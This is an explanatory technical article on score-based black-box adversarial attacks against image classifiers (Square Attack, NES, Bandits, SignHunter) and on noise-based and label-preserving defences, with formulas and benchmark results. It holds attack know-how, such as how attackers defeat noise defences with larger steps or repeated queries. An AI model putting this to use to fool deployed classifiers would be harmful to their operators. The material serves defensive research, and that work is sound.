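# Defences against score-based black-box adversarial attacks

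## What is a score-based attack, and what can a defence change?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, usually with a score for each label it can assign. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. Early attacks assumed full access to the network, which let the attacker compute how each pixel affected the output and change the pixels accordingly. Customers of a company that sells classification over the internet can only send a picture and receive an answer. An attack that uses only this access is called a black-box attack.

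A score-based attack uses the classifier's confidence scores to decide which changes to a picture to keep. Suppose a small change lowers the confidence in "cat" from 87% to 82%. The label is still "cat", but the attacker now knows that the change was worth keeping, and repeats this step until the label flips. (A decision-based attack uses only the label and typically needs far more queries.) The defences relevant here leave the trained classifier in place and alter what the attacker sees. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first defence aimed specifically at score-based attacks to 2021. That defence adds random noise to the incoming picture, while the 2022 paper proposes one that rewrites the scores instead.

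### The margin and the two budgets

For a picture $x$ and $K$ possible classes, the network computes $K$ real numbers $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The class with the largest logit also has the largest probability and is the predicted label. With three classes and logits (5, 3, 1), the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

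What an attacker wants to know is how far the original class is ahead. The margin measures this as the logit of the original class $y$ minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$M(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

For logits (5, 3, 1) the margin is 2. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, succeeds as soon as the margin falls below zero. A targeted attack is harder because it has to reach one particular wrong label. Most of the evidence on these defences concerns untargeted attacks. Some papers, including *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), compute the margin from probabilities instead, which gives 0.75 in this example. Returning probabilities instead of logits does not hide the logit margin from an attacker, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference of their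 logits. Here, $\ln(0.867/0.117)$ recovers the margin of 2, apart from rounding.

One of the two limits on an attacker is the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which caps the change to the picture, $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. Without a cap, the attacker could substitute a photograph of something else. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual choice, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$; under the $\ell_2$ norm, the cap applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 allows a shift of 12.75 out of 255 brightness levels. Chen and colleagues used tighter budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). Success rates at different budgets are not comparable, which accounts for a fair part of the apparent disagreement between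 papers.

The query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make about one image, commonly 2,500 or 10,000. Real services impose similar limits through prices and rate limits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial detector of indecent images that charged at least 2.40 US dollars per thousand queries after the first 2,500. An attack of a million queries would therefore cost about 2,400 dollars, while an attack of a hundred queries would cost almost nothing.

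Within these limits, the attacker may submit any picture, submit the same picture more than once, and read all the returned scores. The attacker cannot access the network's weights, gradients or training data.

### Random search

The simplest way to use the margin is trial and error. Start from the picture with logits (5, 3, 1) and margin 2. The attacker changes some pixels at random, sends the result, and receives logits (4.8, 3.2, 1.0). The margin is now 1.6, lower than 2, so the attacker accepts the candidate and works from it. The next random change brings back (5.1, 2.8, 1.2), a margin of 2.3. That is worse than 1.6 (and worse than the original picture), so the attacker rejects it and tries something else from the picture that scored 1.6. Written as a rule, with $x_k$ the current best picture and $x_{\text{new}}$ the candidate:

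$$x_{k+1} = \begin{cases} x_{\text{new}} & \text{if } M(x_{\text{new}}) < M(x_k) \\ x_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule uses a query only to determine which of two margins is smaller, so a drop from 2 to 1.6 has the same effect as a drop from 2 to 1.99.

The attack's success then depends largely on proposing good candidates. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this that later work on defences treats as the standard attack to test against. Its $\ell_\infty$ version begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. Every later step picks a square at a random position, chooses a random sign for each colour channel, shifts the whole square by $2\varepsilon$ in that direction, and clips the result back into the permitted range. Each colour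 channel of each pixel therefore always differs from the original by the full $\varepsilon$, except where the pixel was already close to black or white. The attacker sends each candidate to the model once and keeps it if the margin is lower than the lowest so far.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. They start at 5% of the picture's area, which is about 50 pixels on a side for a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph. The area halves eight times over a run of 10,000 steps, bringing the side down to about 3 pixels.

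Squares suit the many image networks that are convolutional. These networks slide small square filters across the picture, and a square block completely covers the largest number of filter positions for a given number of altered pixels. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average with single-signed squares, and 401 when they altered the same number of pixels scattered at random with independent signs. Starting from stripes also helped, with a median of 11 queries compared with 26 when starting from uniform random noise. Against another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures on which the attack succeeded.

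Square Attack stores the lowest margin it has seen and compares each new candidate with that stored value, which it never remeasures. Remeasuring would be unnecessary if the classifier always gave the same output for the same image. But if a defence makes the outputs vary, one reading that is very low by chance makes the attack reject later candidates that are real improvements.

### Gradient estimation

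The older approach tries to recover what the black box conceals. The gradient $\nabla M(x)$ lists how steeply the margin rises or falls with each pixel value, and an attacker who had it would move the picture in the opposite direction. Scores give access to it through finite differences. Take a direction $u$ in the space of pictures, move a small distance $\mu$ along it, and compare:

$$\frac{M(x + \mu u) - M(x)}{\mu} \approx \langle \nabla M(x), u \rangle$$

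If the margin goes from 2 to 1.998 for $\mu = 0.01$, the quotient is −0.2, and moving along $u$ lowers the margin at that rate. A smaller $\mu$ approximates the slope more closely, but the two margins then differ by less, so rounding or noise makes up a larger share of the difference.

Doing this one pixel value at a time is hopeless at scale. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, worked out the bill for Inception v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values: 268,204 queries for one gradient, and an attack usually takes many steps. The remedy is to probe a modest number $m$ of random directions and average:

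$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{M(x + \mu u_i) - M(x)}{\mu}\, u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

Directions that raise the margin enter with a positive weight and directions that lower it with a negative one, so the sum leans towards the true gradient. The attacker then takes a step of size $\eta$ against the estimate and projects the result back into the perturbation budget, which the operator $\Pi$ denotes:

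$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\, \hat g(x_t)\big)$$

Ilyas and colleagues applied a version of this method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It queries the model at pairs of opposite points, $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, where $\sigma$ has the same role as $\mu$, and weights $u$ by the difference between the two scores, which makes the estimate less erratic. Each step uses only the sign of each component of the estimate. At 50 queries per gradient, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps. On Inception v3 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, NES reached a randomly chosen target class for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that this is two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks based on gradient estimation.

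Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance, but an attacker can use two known patterns in the gradient to do better. The gradient at one step resembles the gradient at the previous step, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 along the path of an NES attack (1 means an identical direction). Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient values, so the attacker can estimate one number for a whole tile of pixels. Bandits, the attack the three researchers proposed, carries the previous estimate forward, corrects it with new queries, and works on tiles. In untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Inception v3, it cut the failure rate from NES's 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117.

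In an experiment from the same work, a one-step attack used the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the gradient's components and random signs for the rest. More than 60% of ImageNet images were still misclassified. Score-based attacks normally work with poor gradient estimates, so a defence that only makes the estimate poor achieves little.

SignHunter, introduced in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), builds on that experiment by ignoring the gradient's magnitudes and searching only for its signs. The attacker guesses plus or minus at random for every pixel value and queries the model with the picture shifted accordingly. The attacker then flips all the signs at once, and keeps the flip if the score moves the right way. The attacker repeats this test on the first half of the signs, the second half, each quarter, each eighth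 and so on. Suppose all the gradient components have equal magnitude and the initial guess is right in the first half of the picture and wrong in the second. SignHunter then recovers every sign in three queries, whereas flipping the signs one by one would take one query more than there are pixel values. Real gradients are less regular, but Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found the magnitudes concentrated enough for large blocks to be informative early on.

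Researchers disagree on which family SignHunter belongs to. Chen and colleagues list it with random search, while *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) counts it as gradient estimation. Both classifications are defensible because the method searches for a property of the gradient by accepting and rejecting flips.

### How quickly an undefended classifier falls

Researchers in this field often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked pictures for which the attacker gets a wrong label within both budgets. Accuracy under attack is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

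*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) provides the most convenient recent baseline, with results for the main attacks against undefended networks at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: success rate | Average queries | ResNet-50 on ImageNet: success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
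| Square Attack | 100% | 115 | 100% | 74 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 213 | 100% | 314 |
| Bandits | 100% | 213 | 99.6% | 428 |
| NES | 99.5% | 347 | 99.3% | 1,406 |

The 74 queries for Square Attack on ImageNet are close to the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported in 2019 for the same type of network and the same budget, so this baseline looks reliable. The averages cover only successful attacks, which hardly matters when nearly every attack succeeds. But a defence that stops all but the easiest cases can show a lower average than no defence at all, so the query count for a defended model means little without the success rate.

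At their tighter budgets, Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy of a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.78% to 39.38% after 100 Square Attack queries per picture, and to 0.09% after 2,500. On ImageNet at 4/255, 2,500 Square Attack queries reduced a WideResNet-50's accuracy from 77.11% to 9.25%, while NES reduced it only to 64.93%. A defence tested mainly on NES at a small budget would therefore have faced only a weak attack.

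A network's architecture also affects how well it resists attack. Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries and $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on pictures that their networks had all labelled correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.6% on a WideResNet-50, 3.1% on a RegNet-Y and 15.1% on the newer MaxViT-T. They used no other attack in their main tests because, they said, Bandits and SignHunter were too weak in their setting to give meaningful results.

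### Where a defence can act

A defender could retrain the network on adversarial examples, which is called adversarial training. This takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained WideResNet-28 had 87.02% clean accuracy, against 94.78% for the normal one. Alternatively, the defender could keep the network and alter the incoming picture, the outgoing scores or a computation in between. It then helps to distinguish the true margin, which the network computes for the picture as sent, from the shown margin, which the attacker calculates from the altered output.

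The earliest point of interference is the input. Random Noise Defense adds a little fresh Gaussian noise to each incoming picture before the network sees it, so the shown margin is the true margin of a slightly different picture. In the notation of Fu and colleagues, with $D$ for the defender's operation,

$$M_{\text{shown}}(x) = M(D(x))$$

Randomized Feature Defense adds noise further inside the network, to the internal features, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next. Either way, the defender controls the scores only indirectly, and noise in an unlucky direction can change the predicted label of an ordinary picture.

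A defender can also randomise the logits. Boundary Defense adds noise to them, while Random Logit Scaling, proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies them all by a new random positive number for each query. Added noise can change which class ranks first, but scaling by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order. For example, halving (5, 3, 1) gives (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which leaves the same class on top but reduces the margin from 2 to 1.

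Finally, the defender can alter the logits by a fixed rule that involves no chance. Several of these rules take the true margin and return another number in its place:

$$M_{\text{shown}}(x) = D(M(x))$$

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (Chen et al.) and Dashed Line Defense (Fu et al.) both have this form. For example, the defender can change a margin of 2 to 3 by raising the top logit from 5 to 6 and leaving the others alone. Gradient Confusion Defense (Javeri et al.) is also deterministic, but it uses the network's gradients to choose which false slope to show. All three methods aim to keep the top label. Gradient Confusion Defense also caps the total distortion of the returned probabilities, because honest customers read the same scores as the attacker.

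If a defence randomises its answers, an attacker can repeat a query and average the results. Averaging doesn't help against a fixed rule, which gives the same answer to a repeated query every time, but an attacker with enough time can study the rule.

### Hiding adversarial examples and removing them

Positive scaling and the fixed rules are label-preserving: for every possible picture, the defended system returns the same top label as the bare network. The limits of such a defence follow directly. Write the set of adversarial examples for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ as

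$$A(x) = \{\, x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y \,\}$$

This definition depends on the scores only through the top label. If a defence doesn't change any input's top label, it leaves $A(x)$ unchanged. Every adversarial example still works and is at the same distance from the original picture. The defence only removes the information in the scores that helps an attacker find these examples.

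When Square Attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%, it has found an adversarial example within the budget for all but 0.09% of the pictures, leaving aside those the network already got wrong. Those altered pictures still get the wrong label after a label-preserving defence is added. The defended system's accuracy against the worst permitted change to each picture, called worst-case robustness, can therefore be no higher than 0.09%, however accurate the system is against an attacker who has to search. Adversarial training tries to raise worst-case robustness by moving the boundaries between classes so that fewer pictures have an adversarial example within the budget.

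Chen and colleagues state that their method does not improve worst-case robustness, barely changes the decision boundary, and does not protect against decision-based attacks or against adversarial examples built on a substitute network and then used against the defended one. They also note that their defence would undesirably raise the score on AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for estimating worst-case robustness that includes Square Attack.

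Adding noise to the input, the features or the logits can change the top label from query to query, so an adversarial example close to the boundary may work on one attempt and fail on the next. But the underlying network has not changed, so an example well past the boundary keeps working.

Label-preserving defences return the network's real predicted label even when the margin is misleading, so the attacker always knows when the search has succeeded.

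Chen and colleagues argue that hiding is useful against the threat that deployed systems actually face. An outsider has only the scores and pays for each query, so raising the cost of the search beyond the attacker's budget stops the attack in practice. They call the setting double-blind because the attacker does not know which defence is running and would have to use queries and effort to find out. This is the weakest part of their argument, since a method published with code is not much of a secret. Dashtbani and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence and its implementation, except for the random factor drawn for each query. Fu and colleagues likewise test against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Assuming an informed attacker seems better, and the protection then depends on how easily that attacker can undo the alteration. Dashtbani and colleagues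 concede that enough repeated queries on the same picture could cancel the randomness in their method, but they argue that those queries cost money and make the attacker easier to detect.

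## How does adding random noise slow the attack?

Random search and gradient estimation both rely on differences between margins, and these differences are small compared with the margins themselves. An error too small for an honest customer to notice can therefore be larger than the difference the attacker wants to measure. Four defences published between 2021 and 2023 use random noise to create such an error.

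### Noise on the picture

Small Noise Defense, which Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed, takes one line of code. For every query, the defender draws a new random number for each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\nu$, and adds these numbers to the picture before the network sees it:

$$M_{\text{shown}}(x) = M(x + \nu v), \qquad v \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

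Byun and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.01 or 0.001. At 0.01, a typical pixel value shifts by two or three of the 255 brightness levels. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes the same operation with $\nu$ at 0.01 or 0.02. It adds a mathematical analysis of when the noise works and a way to make a network tolerate more of it.

Noise too weak to change the label can still stop an attack. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and noise with $\nu = 0.01$ in each of them has a total Euclidean length of about 3.9, not far below 5, a common $\ell_2$ perturbation budget on ImageNet. But the noise points in a random direction, which in so many dimensions has almost no overlap with the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The noise therefore moves the margin only a little, and the label normally stays the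 same. An attacker's random probe moves the margin only a little for the same reason, so noise of the same length as the probe disturbs the margin about as much as the probe does.

Byun and colleagues measured the disturbance by sending each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures through the defence 100 times with $\nu = 0.01$. The margin, which they computed from probabilities, had a standard deviation of 0.04 on average.

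### How often the attacker reads a step correctly

Suppose that a candidate truly lowers the margin by 0.02 and that each answer carries an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker compares two answers with independent errors, so the error in their difference has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt 2 \approx 0.141$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of seeing a drop is

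$$P(\text{right sign}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.1\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi(0.141) \approx 0.56$$

The attacker accepts about 56 out of 100 steps that lower the margin by 0.02 and rejects the other 44. It also accepts about 44 out of 100 steps that raise the margin by 0.02. Because it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, the search still moves in the right direction, but slowly. With the standard deviation of 0.04 that Byun and colleagues measured, the attacker would be right about 64% of the time.

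This calculation assumes that the attacker takes a fresh reading of the current picture for each comparison. Square Attack does worse because it compares each candidate with its lowest reading so far. After 100 readings at roughly the same true margin, noise alone will put the lowest about 0.25 below that margin. A candidate that truly lowers the margin by 0.02 will then beat that reading only about 1% of the time.

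When estimating a gradient, the attacker also divides the error by the probe size. In the earlier example, the margin fell by 0.002 for $\mu = 0.01$, a slope of −0.2. If each answer has an error of 0.04, the estimated slope has an error of about 5.7, nearly thirty times the slope itself. The attacker can reduce this error by averaging over many directions, which NES does at every step even against an undefended network.

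### The defender's noise and the attacker's step

Qin and colleagues analysed the contest through the ratio $\nu/\mu$, the size of the defender's noise divided by the size of the attacker's probe. Their main theorem concerns an attacker who estimates the gradient from one random direction per step, within an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$. It assumes that the margin is Lipschitz continuous, which means that moving the picture by a distance $r$ changes the margin by at most $Lr$ for some constant $L$. With a suitable fixed step size, the attacker's path $x_0, \dots, x_Q$ satisfies

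$$\frac{1}{Q+1}\sum_{t=0}^{Q} \mathbb E\,\lVert \nabla M_{\mu,\nu}(x_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\,L^{5/2}\,\varepsilon^{1/2}\,d^{3/2}}{(Q+1)^{1/2}\,\kappa^{1/2}}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt 2}{2}\right)$$

Here $M_{\mu,\nu}$ is the margin after averaging over both the attacker's and the defender's noise, $d$ is the number of input values, and $\kappa$ is the error that averaging over the attacker's noise may introduce. The left side measures how steep the averaged margin is along the path. When it is close to zero, the attacker has reached points where small steps bring no further progress.

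The ratio appears only in the last bracket. The number of queries that guarantees a given value on the left-hand side grows with the square of that bracket. That number is 5.8 times as large as it is without noise when $\nu = \mu$, and about 230 times as large when $\nu = 10\mu$.

An attacker can therefore weaken the defence by taking larger steps, which change the margin more while the defender's noise stays the same. In the worked example, 56% of readings are correct when a step lowers the margin by 0.02, 76% when the drop is 0.1, and 92% when it is 0.2. When Qin and colleagues set both $\nu$ and $\mu$ to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed. They concluded that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, had overestimated the effect of small noise.

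Steps that are too large also weaken the attack, because a finite difference approximates the slope only close to the picture. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the success rate of NES from 94.9% to 77.2% and that of Bandits from 95.0% to 74.3%. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) also found that an intermediate step works best for the attacker. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, they ran NES for 1,000 queries against VGG19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with input noise. The network's accuracy under attack was 93.4% at a step of 0.001, fell to 88.0% at 0.1, and rose again to 93.6% at 0.2.

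### Does the theorem show that noise protects?

Fu and colleagues correctly object that the theorem gives an upper bound on the attacker's error, whereas a defender needs a lower bound. Adding noise raises the upper bound, which weakens the attacker's guarantee, but the actual error may still be small.

The corresponding theorem for random search has the same defect. If $h$ is the true change in the margin from one step, Qin and colleagues prove that

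$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \frac{2L\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}$$

By the Lipschitz condition, $|h|$ is at most $L$ times the length of the step, and a Gaussian step has length about $\mu\sqrt d$. The right side is therefore at least about $2\nu/\mu$. Once the noise is more than half as large as the attacker's step, the bound exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no information, because no probability can exceed 1. This includes the range where Qin and colleagues recommend the defence, with $\nu$ larger than $\mu$.

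Fu and colleagues also call the assumptions overly restrictive, because they require both the margin and its gradient to be Lipschitz continuous. This objection is weaker, because the two theorems above need only the condition on the margin. Networks made of piecewise-linear layers satisfy that condition, though perhaps with a very large $L$. They violate the condition on the gradient, but Qin and colleagues use it only in a separate theorem on averaging attacks. The ratio $\nu/\mu$ is still a useful guide to choosing $\nu$, since attacks in their experiments generally failed more often as it rose. The evidence that noise protects a classifier comes from those experiments rather than from the theorems.

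### Noise inside the network

Randomized Feature Defense, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the output of one or more internal layers and lets the remaining layers process the result as usual. The accompanying analysis comes closer to what Fu and colleagues asked for. It treats the network as linear over short distances, so that the attacker's random step and the defender's noise each shift the margin by a normally distributed amount. Nguyen and colleagues state that the chance of a wrong decision rises with an arctangent expression. Written as a probability, with $\nu$ and $\mu$ as standard deviations, their result becomes

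$$P(\text{wrong decision}) \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt 2\;\frac{\nu}{\mu}\;\frac{\lVert \nabla_{h} M\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x M\rVert}\right)$$

where $\nabla_x M$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels and $\nabla_h M$ is the gradient with respect to the features at the noisy layer. For noise on the picture itself, the two gradients are the same. The attacker then decides wrongly 4% of the time when $\nu$ is a tenth of $\mu$, 30% when they are equal, and 48% when $\nu$ is ten times $\mu$. The probability can never exceed 50%, so beyond a certain point more noise adds almost nothing. An attack that still makes 70% of its decisions correctly has plenty to work with, which fits the near-perfect success of NES at $\nu = \mu = 0.01$.

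This formula estimates the error itself, so more noise does imply more wrong decisions. But it applies to only a single comparison, and only if the network is close to linear over the distances involved.

The ratio of the two gradients depends on the layer, and a defender choosing a layer has to weigh this ratio against lost accuracy. Where the gradient is large, noise also moves the margins of ordinary pictures further and changes more of their labels. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compared layers at equal accuracy loss. For each picture, they divided the margin by the size of the gradient at the layer to estimate how much noise the picture tolerates before its label changes. They then chose the noise level at which about 1% of pictures would change label, and calculated how strongly this noise would disturb an attacker. On VGG19, the first few layers were no better than the input, while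 deeper layers allowed more disturbance for the same loss. A layer suits the defence if the pictures with large gradients there also have large margins, since those margins can move further before the label changes.

At a fixed noise level, adding noise to a deeper layer does not always give a better defence. When noise was added to one layer at a time, ViT, a transformer network, kept 77.3% accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square Attack with noise at layer 1, but only 48.3% with the same noise at layer 11. The gradients in ViT shrank with depth, as the theory would predict. VGG fitted the theory less well. Of the four layers tested, layer 15 had the second-largest gradient but the lowest accuracy against Square Attack, 50.6%. In practice, each network needs its own search. Dashtbani and colleagues settled on noise levels between 0.35 and 3 for four networks.

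In the original comparison on CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues allowed each defence to lower clean accuracy by about 2% and ran Square Attack for 10,000 queries. VGG19 kept 58.4% accuracy with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise. The advantage of feature noise was much smaller on ResNet-50 (52.8% against 48.8%) and negligible on the transformer DeiT (67.9% against 67.6%). On ImageNet, where the defences lowered clean accuracy by about 1%, input noise did better on ResNet-50 (39.5% against 36.0%).

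### Noise on the scores

Boundary Defense, which Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced, adds noise only when the network is unsure. If the highest probability is above a threshold $\theta$, the customer gets the true scores. Otherwise the defender adds Gaussian noise to every score and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. Aithal and Li call these scores "softmax logits", but in the terms used here they are the probabilities after softmax:

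$$p_{\text{shown}} = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } \max_i p_i > \theta \\ \operatorname{clip}(p + v,\, 0,\, 1), \quad v \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea is that ordinary pictures usually receive a confident answer, while an attacker who pushes a picture from one class to another has to pass through a region of low confidence. The noise can therefore be strong in that region. Aithal and Li recommend $\theta = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ for ImageNet. Among 1,000 random noise values of that size, the largest is typically about 0.32. This exceeds the network's highest probability in the region, so the returned label is often arbitrary. The noise also affects ordinary pictures with such low confidence, but these are rare enough that accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 1.5%.

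The weakness is that an attack can succeed without the top probability falling below the threshold $\theta$. If only two classes have non-negligible probabilities, both are at about 0.5 where the label changes, so a threshold of 0.3 never triggers the noise. The results of Aithal and Li for untargeted attacks fit this explanation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Square Attack succeeded on 89% of pictures with $\theta = 0.5$ but on only 10% with $\theta = 0.7$. On ImageNet, SimBA, a simpler random-search attack, succeeded on 96% with $\theta = 0.3$ and on none with $\theta = 0.4$. Square Attack was harder to stop on ImageNet, succeeding on 38% with $\theta = 0.3$, 30% with $\theta = 0.4$ and 15% with $\theta = 0.6$.

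Aithal and Li's main results were for the harder targeted attacks. With the recommended settings, the success rate of NES on 100 ImageNet pictures fell from 100% to 8%, and SimBA's fell from 96.5% to 2%. Larger query budgets and different step sizes made little difference, but Aithal and Li did not test an attacker who averages repeated answers.

### Fine-tuning a network to tolerate more noise

Because the ratio $\nu/\mu$ matters so much, a defender would like to raise $\nu$, but ordinary networks lose accuracy as the input noise grows. Qin and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the network on pictures with added Gaussian noise, so that it learned to label noisy pictures correctly. In their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments, they fine-tuned for 50 passes through the training data. This let them raise $\nu$ from 0.02 to 0.05.

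The attacks were tuned, in step size and averaging, to do the most damage. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, fine-tuning with the larger noise cut the success rate of Square Attack from 88.4% to 62.2%, that of Bandits from 52.2% to 15.9%, and that of NES from 95.0% to 48.4%. Clean accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary network with the smaller noise. Part of this improvement does not depend on noise at query time, since the success rate of NES against the fine-tuned network was 59.3% without it.

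On an ImageNet ResNet-50, fine-tuning barely helped against Square Attack, the strongest attack, reducing its success rate from 89.9% to 85.4%. Square Attack shifts each chosen colour value by up to $2\varepsilon$, or 0.1 at the budget used here, so even noise of 0.05 is not large compared with its steps. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights and suitable training data, so the defence loses much of the convenience of leaving the trained classifier unchanged.

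### Early results and the 2026 measurements

In the first tests, Byun and colleagues reported that noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks on ImageNet from 87.9% to 10.0% at 20,000 queries. But three of the six attacks used only the predicted label, and the six did not include NES or Square Attack. The tests also used an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, which is tighter than the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, since that permits changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to about 19 on an ImageNet picture. A tighter budget forces the attacker to take smaller steps, whose effects are harder to detect through the noise.

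Dashtbani and colleagues tested Square Attack with both budgets on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with input noise of 0.01. It succeeded on 32.4% of pictures with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and on 89.8% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. Their main comparison in 2026 used the larger $\ell_\infty$ budget and 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives each attack's success rate and the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

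| Network and defence | Accuracy change | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| No defence | – | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | −0.78 | 96.3% | 46.6% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | −3.44 | 88.4% | 54.9% | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| Feature noise | −0.64 | 84.9% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
| Output noise | −0.44 | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
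| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | | |
| No defence | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | −0.9 | 97.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 64.5% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | −2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Feature noise | −0.2 | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Output noise | −2.2 | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |

All the defences hinder the attacks, but Square Attack still succeeds on at least about two thirds of the pictures in every row. NES loses the least at the lower level of input noise, probably because it combined 30 samples per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, which cancelled out part of the noise. In the original 2021 tests, Qin and colleagues reported an even higher success rate for their tuned Square Attack, 89.9% compared with 75.5% here, with the same input noise of 0.02 on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

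On ResNet-18, feature noise defends better than input noise against NES, Square Attack and SignHunter and reduces accuracy less, but it defends worse against Bandits. Nguyen and colleagues found that feature noise had a large advantage against Square Attack on VGG19, but this did not carry over to VGG-16, a closely related network. On VGG-16, feature noise lowered accuracy by 2.99 points and held Square Attack to 54.4%, while input noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by 0.51 points and held it to 55.1%. Feature noise was still the better defence against NES and SignHunter.

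The rows for output noise may not test Boundary Defense fairly. Dashtbani and colleagues describe it as adding noise to the logits and list a single setting, $c = 1$, with no confidence threshold. Their version may therefore add noise to every answer, whereas Aithal and Li add it only to uncertain ones. The results also vary widely between models, with Square Attack succeeding on 66.2% of pictures for ResNet-18 and 95.5% for VGG-16.

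Doubling the input noise raised the success rate of the Bandits attack on all three CIFAR-10 networks in the study, from 46.6% to 54.9% on ResNet-18. One likely reason is that noise alone can change the label. If a picture near the boundary has a 1% chance of a wrong label on each query, an attacker who sends 500 queries has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Whether this counts as a success depends on the definition. Nguyen and colleagues count an adversarial example only if the network's average output gives the wrong label, which excludes wrong labels caused only by a chance draw of noise.

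Fu and colleagues also tested input noise in 2026 and got more favourable results. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, noise of 0.02 raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on ImageNet from 1.6% to 53.3%, and that of a MaxViT-T from 15.1% to 73.0%. The smaller query budget explains little of the difference from the results of Dashtbani and colleagues, whose successful Square Attacks on ResNet-50 took 179 queries on average at this noise level. At most about 7% of those attacks can have needed more than 2,500 queries. Most of the difference must come from the networks, the attack code or the definition of success.

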